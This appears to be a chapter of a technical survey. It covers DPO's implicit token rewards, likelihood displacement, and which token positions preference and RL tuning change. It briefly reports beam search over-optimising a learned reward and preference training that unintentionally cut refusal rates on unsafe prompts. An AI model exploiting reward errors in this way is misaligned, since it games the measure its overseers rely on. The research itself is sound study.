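The model's predicted probability that a person prefers y⁺ is σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Minimising this loss fits a reward model to the pairs in the usual way, except that the reward is β times the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities. This is called the implicit reward.

In the toy model with β = 1 and a reward of ln 7 for "bb", people who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer "bb" to "ba" seven times out of eight. Training starts with π equal to ρ, so the margin is 0 and the predicted probability that "bb" is preferred is 50%. Over many labels, the average loss for this pair is lowest when the margin is ln 7.

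One gradient step changes the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Within a pair, every token of the preferred response gets the same positive multiplier, and every token of the rejected response gets the same negative one. DPO therefore shares GRPO's difficulty of using one number for a whole response.

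### The same loss, derived from tokens

Rafailov and colleagues point out a mismatch between this derivation and PPO, which works with values at every prefix. They rederive DPO for tokens by solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(sa), and writing Q(s, a) in terms of the optimal policy:

r(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / ρ(a | s)] + V(s) − V(sa)

Adding up the rewards along a response cancels every value except the prompt's:

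Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ) = V(x) + Σₜ β log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / ρ(yₜ | sₜ)]

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(x) cancels in the comparison, just as Z(x) did. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, which gives the DPO loss again. Zhong and colleagues independently reached the same result and identified the term that would invalidate it, the gap between the expected and actual values of the next prefix. That gap is zero as long as each token leads to exactly one prefix, which is no longer the case when a user or a tool adds text.

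The token derivation leaves the training procedure unchanged, but it gives a meaning to the individual log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the expression

β log [π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)]

can stand for any class of token-level rewards. A class here contains all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, so they imply the same preferences between complete responses. The log-ratio picks out one member of each class, namely the advantage under the optimal policy. The table compares the original toy reward with this member.

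| Token | Original reward | Log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| b at the start | 0 | 0.92 |
| a at the start | 0 | −0.47 |
| b after b | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| a after b | 0 | −1.39 |
| a or b after a | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.48 for "bb" and −0.47 for each of the other three responses. The difference is 1.95, or ln 7, as in the original reward. But the log-ratios give most of the credit to the first b, which makes the reward reachable, and penalise an a after b, which puts the reward out of reach.

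The theorem guarantees that some language model has the right log-ratios, assuming that the model can assign any set of probabilities. Training may not find that model. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

### What preference pairs determine

In the pair "bb" and "ba", both responses start with b, so the first token's log-ratio appears in the margin once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two terms cancel, and so do their gradients. The model can learn from this pair that b is a better second token after b, but not that b is a good first token.

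In real responses, too, a preference pair gives no direct signal about any token before the two responses diverge. Training can still change the probabilities of these shared tokens as a side effect, because the network uses the same parameters for all prefixes.

Suppose a developer collects unlimited preference labels, but only for "bb" against "ba", and each prefix has its own logits. DPO would raise the probability of b after b from 0.5 to the optimal 0.875, but leave the probability of an initial b at 0.2, although the optimum is 0.5. The resulting policy is the same as the one obtained by counting only the immediate reward.

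Once two responses have diverged, the label constrains only the sum of the remaining log-ratios. Suppose there are unlimited labels comparing "bb" with "aa", which differ from the first token. People again prefer "bb" seven times out of eight, so the margin should again be ln 7. Three next-token distributions contribute to this margin, and many combinations of them give the same total. If each prefix has its own logits and the gradient steps are small, training ends at the values in the third column.

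| Probability | Reference model | DPO on "bb" against "aa" only | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| b at the start | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| b after b | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.875 |
| b after a | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The trained model predicts these labels perfectly, yet it has learned to write "b" after "a", which earns no reward. Training attributed part of the defeat of "aa" to its final "a", although the first token had already ensured that "aa" would lose. More labels for the same pair wouldn't correct this, but labels for "ab" against "aa" would, because people would choose each of them half the time. Adding "bb" against "ba" determines the last unknown, and the three comparisons together give exactly the optimal policy.

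To determine all differences in total reward, the comparisons generally have to link every response to every other, directly or through a chain. This is sufficient if each comparison has enough labels and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward differences then determine the optimal response probabilities, and therefore every next-token probability and every advantage. The token-level reward remains undetermined, because shaping it doesn't change any preference.

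No real preference dataset has enough comparisons to link every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ responses of just ten tokens, and linking them all would take almost as many comparisons. Preference datasets typically have one or a few pairs per prompt, and often one label per pair. When a pair has only one label, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows. One label for "bb" over "ba" would therefore push the probability of b after b towards 1, past the optimal 0.875, until the developer stopped training.

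For nearly all prefixes, then, a DPO model's token scores come from how the network generalises. These scores might still be good. A network trained on thousands of pairs in which the worse summary contains a false number could learn that false numbers are bad, even though no label marked the numbers themselves. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

### Credit assignment and search on Reddit summaries

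Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in Pythia 2.8B, a language model they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, somebody had told an interviewer that they expected a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and had received an offer of 38,000. The researchers took a correct summary and introduced two errors, changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. They then coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens had log-ratios close to those in the correct summary. The second error stood out even though it came after the first.

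This is weak evidence for credit assignment. The main text shows one example, which the researchers selected and edited, and they describe their observations as qualitative. Both errors are blatant, since a company offering somebody six times what they asked for would be unusual in any text. A stronger test would insert many errors of different kinds at known positions and count how often the lowest score falls on the error. It would also compare the scores with simpler signals, such as each token's probability under the untuned model.

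The second test was quantitative. Many systems improve a model's output by searching over partial responses with a separately trained value network. Rafailov and colleagues show that this extra network is unnecessary if the policy is optimal. For a partial response from the prompt x to a prefix s, the cancellation above gives

rewards so far + β log ρ(partial response) + V(s) = V(x) + β log π*(partial response)

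V(x) is the same for all candidates, so ranking them by their probability under π* is the same as ranking them by reward, reference probability and future value together. Standard beam search ranks partial responses by probability at each step and extends a fixed number of the most probable ones, called beams.

The researchers ran the search on DPO models trained with three values of β. For 256 held-out prompts, they asked GPT-4 to compare the results with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, which the researchers consider comparable to published gains from search with a separate value network. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

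Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which a thorough search finds text that exploits errors in a learned reward. The decline fits that account, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Beam search can also find better text from a model trained without preference labels, so a gain from five beams doesn't prove that the token scores contain accurate future values.

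### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Developers who use DPO often notice that the preferred responses in their data become less probable during training. This can happen while the loss falls, because the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 5 and the loss falls. The 0.14 of probability they lose goes to responses that aren't in the pair.

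Rafailov and colleagues argue that one should expect a decline. Averaged over text sampled from the reference model, the implicit reward is

E[β log (π/ρ)] = −β KL(ρ ‖ π)

which is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the two models differ. In the toy problem the average falls to −0.28 at the optimum, because "aa", "ab" and "ba" make up 90% of the reference model's responses and all three become less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on the preferred responses before running DPO. The reference model then imitates those responses, so they resemble its own samples and their average log-ratio should fall too. In the summarisation runs, the implicit rewards of both responses fell when the researchers had fine-tuned first. Without that stage they found no clear trend, and the preferred responses stayed above zero.

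The identity is correct, but it applies to any change in a model, including one made by PPO. It gives only the average over the reference model's samples, so it doesn't show what happens to a particular preferred response or which responses gain the lost probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied both questions in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the decline likelihood displacement, and argue that none of fine-tuning beforehand, long responses or large datasets is needed to explain it. Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time, with a statement that the model had to accept or reject in a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

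| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" as well as another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah" as well as other spellings of "no" |

The result in the first row is harmless to a reader, because " Yes" with a leading space is a different token with the same meaning. In the other two rows, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results in models trained without the fine-tuning stage.

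The identity still explains part of this. A token with a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so any large change to the distribution has to reduce that probability. But the identity doesn't require a fall to 0.03, because the model could have widened the margin by lowering only the dispreferred token's probability.

Razin and colleagues explain this by how the network computes logits. It represents the prefix and each token in the vocabulary as vectors, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the prefix vector. DPO moves the prefix vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. When the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common, and the remaining direction may favour tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings.

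A made-up example with one-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Suppose the token vectors are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", and "No" is preferred to "Never". The preferred vector minus the dispreferred one is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training increases the prefix's vector. An increase of 1 changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". "No" rises by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises by 2 relative to "No".

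For longer responses, the similarity of the prefix vectors matters too. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the prefix vectors over all positions in the preferred and the dispreferred response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a pair as

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is an inner product and the second a squared length. They derive it in a simplified model that treats each prefix vector as a free parameter, so it needed testing on real networks. They sorted the pairs in a standard preference dataset by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained on each subset separately. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost probability, and with low scores they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

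Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts, even when it is trained to prefer refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on new prompts. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the label only marked which refusal was better.

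The shared-prefix argument may explain the drop in refusals. If both refusals open with the same words, those words cancel, and the pair provides no training signal to keep refusing. The rest of the update can then change whether the model refuses as a side effect. Pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer don't have this weakness, and they tended to have lower CHES scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised term for the preferred response did. The benefit disappeared when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept, so the fix discards most of the data.

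The two accounts mostly explain different things. The identity gives a reason to expect some decline on average, and the vector geometry explains why the decline can be severe and where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement must often be harmless.

### Using the token scores as rewards

If the log-ratios contain useful credit assignment, PPO should learn faster from them than from one score at the end. Zhong and colleagues tested this with Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), whose gains over ordinary PPO the previous section reported. RTO first trains a model π_DPO on preference pairs. PPO then trains a separate policy π, and each token earns

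β₁ log [π_DPO(a | s) / ρ(a | s)] − β₂ log [π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)]

The second term is the usual KL penalty. A small reward model also scores the whole response, and the last token receives that score, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

Zhong and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B that received the reward at different points. The table gives their win rates on two chat benchmarks, corrected for length and style.

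| Method | Where the learned reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Delayed version | At the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Shaping only | At every token, with the total from the ordinary reward model | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| PPO | At the end of the response | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DPO | No reinforcement learning | 17.4 | 13.2 |

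RTO and the delayed version give each response the same total reward, so the difference in their performance comes from how that reward is distributed over tokens. The shaping-only version subtracts, at the last token, the sum of the response's DPO scores, so the total reward comes only from the ordinary reward model. It did about as well as RTO, so the gain came from using the DPO model's token scores as reward shaping, not from its score for the whole response. RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data, and kept improving after PPO had levelled off.

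Zhong and colleagues support this with a theorem about finding the best response of length H from a vocabulary of size A. With one score per response, a learner may have to try all Aᴴ responses. With token-level rewards, Aᵏ⁺¹ trials can be enough, where k is small if a strong model concentrates its probability on a few responses. For A = 2, H = 10 and k = 3, that means 16 trials instead of 1,024. But the theorem assumes correct token rewards, given by the log-probabilities of that strong model. In practice, RTO has to learn its token rewards from labels on whole responses. The theorem therefore shows the benefit of good credit assignment but not how to achieve it.

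A denser reward can help even if it contains little information about which tokens mattered. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention weights of an ordinary reward model, which set how much each token contributes to the model's internal representation of the text. The method averages the weights in the last layer and gives each token that share of the final score. As a control, the researchers also divided the score equally among all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

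| Task | Attention weights | Equal shares | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

On dialogue, giving every token an equal share of the reward achieved about 86% of the gain from attention weights, although equal shares don't distinguish good tokens from bad. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single score at the end, so the attention weights seem to have carried real information there. The differences on summaries were within the margin of error. Ordinary RLHF became unstable when the researchers forced the reviews to be longer, while all the versions with a reward at every token stayed stable. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention weights to the one trained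 with ordinary RLHF 69% of the time, but that comparison didn't include equal shares.

Attention weights are always positive, so every token in a response gets a reward of the same sign, and a good sentence in a bad response gets a negative reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats good and bad passages alike if the reward model attends to both. DPO's log-ratios, by contrast, can be positive for one token and negative for the next.

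Chan and colleagues also prove that their method preserves the optimal policy, but their proof uses a potential function that depends on the final score. A true potential function can depend only on the prefix, and the final score isn't known until the response is complete. Their conclusion still holds for the version with a fixed total, because each complete response earns the same total as before.

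### Scoring steps in mathematical reasoning

Token scores can also be used to check solutions to maths problems. Training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, usually requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd creates these labels by sampling continuations from each step, so a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 samples.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, replaced the step labels with a reward model whose score is β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]. They trained it only on whether the final answer was correct, then read off the log-ratio for each step. They prove that the sum of log-ratios up to a prefix s equals

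β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where r is the model's own score for a complete response and the average is over the reference model's continuations of s. After an initial b in the toy optimum, the two possible completions have scores of ln 4.375 and ln 0.625. The average of their exponentials is 2.5, and ln 2.5 is 0.92, as in the first table. This number lies between the plain average of the two scores, 0.50, and the higher score, 1.48.

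The result holds for every π, trained or not, because the probabilities π assigns to all continuations add up to 1. The score of a partial solution is therefore always consistent with the model's scores for complete solutions, but errors in those scores carry over to the partial score. The theorem doesn't show that the steps' scores are accurate, so that still requires evidence.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They then had it choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three models, including the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The version trained with DPO chose a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their own implementation of Math-Shepherd and 45.8% for the probabilities of the Llama model before this training. A version trained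 on single responses with a standard classification loss reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd used about 39 times as much computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the DPO version, though the labels were noisy.

These results show that the log-ratios can rank complete solutions with little compute. The results are weaker evidence about single steps, because nobody checked whether the lowest-scoring step contained the mistake.

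After DPO training as a scorer, the Llama model also became worse at writing solutions itself, and the share of test problems it solved fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Only one of the four loss functions improved the model's own solutions, raising the share to 46.6%, and it produced the worst scorer. A model can score solutions well and still write poor ones, even though the algebra makes each model the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. Training tested the reward only on sampled solutions, so the model could rank those correctly while moving probability to poor solutions outside the data, as likelihood displacement would predict.

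### What the scores generalise from

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a model can be much better at scoring answers than at writing them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but the model wrote no valid routes.

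They prove that a model's implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly even if the model rarely writes a correct one, because the reward measures how much tuning changed a response's probability. To separate them by a margin δ, the model need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β is ln 7 and the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, a tuned model can achieve this margin and still write a correct response at most seven times in a billion.

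Razin and colleagues compared how well implicit rewards and ordinary reward models generalise. Ordinary reward models compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and used the same preference pairs and the same loss. The main finding was that the ordinary reward models were more often the more accurate of the two when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code, which were absent from the training data.

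Their analysis attributes the difference to the implicit reward's greater dependence on specific tokens. Two responses with the same meaning have similar internal representations, so training an ordinary reward model to score one higher also raises the other's score. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, and raising it for one wording may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. This seriously limits token-level credit, because the scores may partly reflect which words appeared in preferred responses. RTO's results show that scores with this weakness can still speed up training, at least when the prompts and responses resemble the preference data.

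Some methods build the comparison of tokens into the loss. Zhong and colleagues included one of these, token-level DPO (TDPO), as a baseline. It scored 20.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.4 for DPO, and both scored 13.2 on Arena-Hard. *TokenRatio* (2026) argues that most such methods only divide the comparison of two responses over time steps, without ensuring that the choice at each prefix is optimal. It proposes Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which assumes a Bradley–Terry model for next tokens at the same prefix. It derives a family of losses that match probability ratios and include DPO's loss. One version of TBPO learns a baseline for each prefix, and another normalises the advantages instead. The paper claims that TBPO produces better and more varied responses and trains more stably than DPO and earlier token-level methods on instruction following, dialogue and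 summarisation.

TBPO learns from ordinary preference pairs, so its labels still compare whole responses. Two responses offer different tokens at the same prefix only where they first diverge, and even there the label also reflects everything that follows. TBPO therefore has to rely on its assumption about next tokens for the token-level information that the labels don't provide. People could provide that information directly by comparing several continuations of one candidate token with several continuations of another at the same prefix. Averaging over the continuations would separate the token's effect from the effect of whatever text happened to follow it, but would require many more labels for every token tested.

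## Where in a response does tuning change the model?

We can see where in a response training changed the model by comparing the tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of the reference model. The KL divergence makes this comparison exact because it splits into contributions from individual prefixes.

### The divergence, prefix by prefix

For a tuned model π and a reference model ρ,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ ρ(· | sₜ))]

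where π(· | sₜ) is the next-token distribution at the prefix sₜ and E is the average over responses sampled from π. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove this from the chain rule. The log-ratio of the t-th token depends only on the first t tokens. Averaging it over the t-th token, with the prefix held fixed, gives the next-token divergence at that prefix. The average that remains is over the prefixes that π writes. In an equivalent form, which *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) states as a theorem, the weight of each prefix is the probability that a response from the first model begins with it.

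At the optimum of the toy problem, the next-token divergence is 0.22 at the start, 0.32 at the prefix "b" and 0 at the prefix "a". The optimal policy reaches "b" half the time, so the total is 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.38, as in the earlier table. The reference model reaches "b" only 20% of the time, so averaging the same divergences over its responses would give 0.29, which is neither KL(π ‖ ρ) nor KL(ρ ‖ π).

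To apply the identity, a researcher samples responses from the tuned model, feeds them to both the tuned and original models, and compares the two next-token distributions at every position. This takes one forward pass per model for each response. Many studies then count the positions that changed, but this count can miss a large total divergence made up of many small changes. For example, 5,000 positions with a divergence of 0.001 add as much to the total as five positions with a divergence of 1.

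### Early measurements on chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token, and checked how the untuned model ranked each token given the same prefix. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the untuned model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only about 5–8% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", while the facts in an answer mostly appeared where the models agreed. The KL divergence between the two models also shrank as responses went on.

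Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning is largely "superficial", meaning the model learns an assistant's style and draws its knowledge from pretraining. As further evidence, they found that untuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions when given a system prompt and three example answers in that style.

Comparing token ranks can overlook changes that matter for sampling. Suppose tuning raises the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 at each of 100 positions. Every position counts as unchanged because the top token's rank stays the same, but the probability of sampling all 100 top tokens rises from about 0.00003 to 0.37.

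In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between the tuned and untuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, paired with answers written by another model. For both models, the two versions differed much more at the first few tokens than later. Making the untuned Llama model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" was alone enough to reduce the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%.

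The tuned models would rarely write these answers themselves, so the measured divergences don't add up to KL(π ‖ ρ). The Llama chat model opened 96.1% of its own responses to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The identity therefore gives almost no weight to prefixes from deep inside a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues argue that divergence is low there because, once a model reliably opens with a refusal, RLHF rarely samples such prefixes and so does little to change how the model continues them.

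To remedy this, they trained on those prefixes directly, fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 256 examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's original responses, to preserve its other behaviour. The divergence at later tokens became much higher, while the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that applying DPO in stages also strengthens its effect on later tokens. Between positions 20 and 100 of rejected responses, the average suppression of unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0. The concentration on early tokens therefore depends on which prefixes the training covers.

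### Sparse changes in reasoning models

Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning. One was trained with SimpleRL, which is based on GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in token probabilities. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem from the tuned models and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

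The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used Lin and colleagues' ranking method and also found far fewer shifted tokens after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning. A KL penalty can't be the only reason for the sparsity, since DAPO doesn't have one.

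The exact percentages depend on the sampling settings. Meng and colleagues compared the distributions after truncated sampling with a threshold of 0.7. If a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99, truncation leaves only that token in both distributions and the measured change is zero, although the KL divergence between the full distributions is 0.24. The changes remained sparse with other thresholds and with estimates of the full distributions, so truncation alone doesn't explain the sparsity.

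On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But in individual responses, large changes occurred throughout. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model.

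*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at prefixes written by the base model. In four pairs of Qwen models tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top tokens differed at 1–4% of positions. The paper's table shows that the tuned model's choice fell outside the base model's top five at 0.01–0.12% of positions, although the paper claims this never happened. Together, the two studies show that the base and tuned models mostly agree on prefixes written by either model.

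### Training only where the model is uncertain

The changes in Akgül and colleagues' models came mostly at positions with high entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often start a new line of reasoning.

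Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, using gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained with ordinary DAPO.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
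| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on the other 80% alone did much worse. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so the largest model's gain of 7.7 points is about two problems. The average gains over six maths benchmarks were 0.5, 3.0 and 4.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because both versions scored low.

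Most tokens could plausibly be left out. Under the policy gradient formula, sampling a token with a probability of 0.99 changes its logit by only 0.01 times the multiplier. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) adds an information-theoretic argument. When the next token is almost certain, learning whether the response succeeded can't, on average, change its distribution much. A rare token could still matter a great deal, and Meng and colleagues found that DAPO did change some confident predictions. Neither argument explains why leaving tokens out would improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving them out helps the model keep exploring, since overall entropy stayed higher.

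This experiment shows where a useful training signal comes from. The model may also change at other positions, because all prefixes share the same parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter model, though, the pattern of uncertainty stayed largely the same. Of the 20% of positions where the trained model was most uncertain, 86.67% were also in the base model's top 20%.

Later results suggest that entropy is an imperfect guide for choosing tokens. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) confirmed over three runs that choosing high-entropy tokens beats choosing tokens at random in text-only reasoning, but the two did about equally well with models that also process images. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while "Wait" and "Perhaps" were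 common among the least probable tokens. This may not contradict Wang and colleagues, who averaged entropy over all uses of a word. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) reports that giving improbable tokens too much weight can destabilise training.

High entropy can also be a sign that the model is failing. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found higher token entropy in failed responses across six training objectives and two model sizes. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) selected tokens by how widely the model spread its attention over earlier text, and warned that training on selected tokens can make responses much shorter.

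### Swapping tokens between models

A large change in token probabilities may not affect the answer. Meng and colleagues tested whether it does by having one model write a response while the other chose some of the tokens. The second model chose the token wherever the divergence between the two exceeded a threshold, up to a fixed number of times, and the first model then finished alone. The table gives the average number of tokens changed, their share of the response, and the accuracy before and after.

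| Problems and training | Tuned tokens in base responses | Accuracy (%) | Base tokens in tuned responses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 → over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 → under 4 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5 → over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 → under 4.5 |

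Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token accounted for the gain. The losses in the last column are harder to interpret than the gains, because many kinds of disruption can spoil a solution but few can improve one.

Akgül and colleagues ran a similar test in which both models always chose their most likely token. Replacing the base model's token with the tuned model's at every disagreement necessarily matched the tuned model's accuracy exactly, because the procedure reproduces the tuned model's response token by token. Substituting random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens gave no improvement. Using the tuned model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2 matched the tuned model in one pair and clearly improved on the base model in the others.

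*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) tested whether position alone could explain such gains. Replacing about 4% of tokens, chosen where a base and a reasoning model disagreed strongly, worked better than replacing a random 25% or the first 25%. With a pair of Llama models, recovering 91% of the gap in problems solved within eight attempts required replacing about 20% of tokens. DeepSeek had made the Llama reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses, so the denser changes fit Meng and colleagues' comparison.

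Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined the opening token separately from later ones. They used 120 AIME problems and two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' top tokens differed, in which case they took the tuned model's top token.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
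| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Tuned model's top token at every disagreement | 18.4 |
| Tuned model | 19.3 |

The replacements affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77–109%. Every response with these replacements began with "Alright", the tuned model's usual first word. That word alone accounted for 35% of the gain, but the later replacements contributed more. The third row shows that being more decisive at the same positions was not enough.

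### Few changed tokens, different responses

Suppose tuning changes only the first token of a 100-token response, raising the probability of b from 0.2 to 0.98. At the other 99 positions, the tuned and base models give the same probabilities after the same prefix, so a researcher would find a change at only 1% of positions. Yet 98% of responses now begin with b, up from 20%. If the continuations of a and b have nothing in common, most of the tuned model's text is text that the base model would rarely have written. The KL divergence between the models' response distributions is still only about 1.5 nats, because only the first token contributes to it.

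Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows this effect in real responses. The base model's solutions averaged 3,248 tokens and the tuned model's 6,504. Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens raised its average to 6,217. The base model still wrote the other 96%, but the few replacements gave it prefixes from which it wrote much longer solutions.

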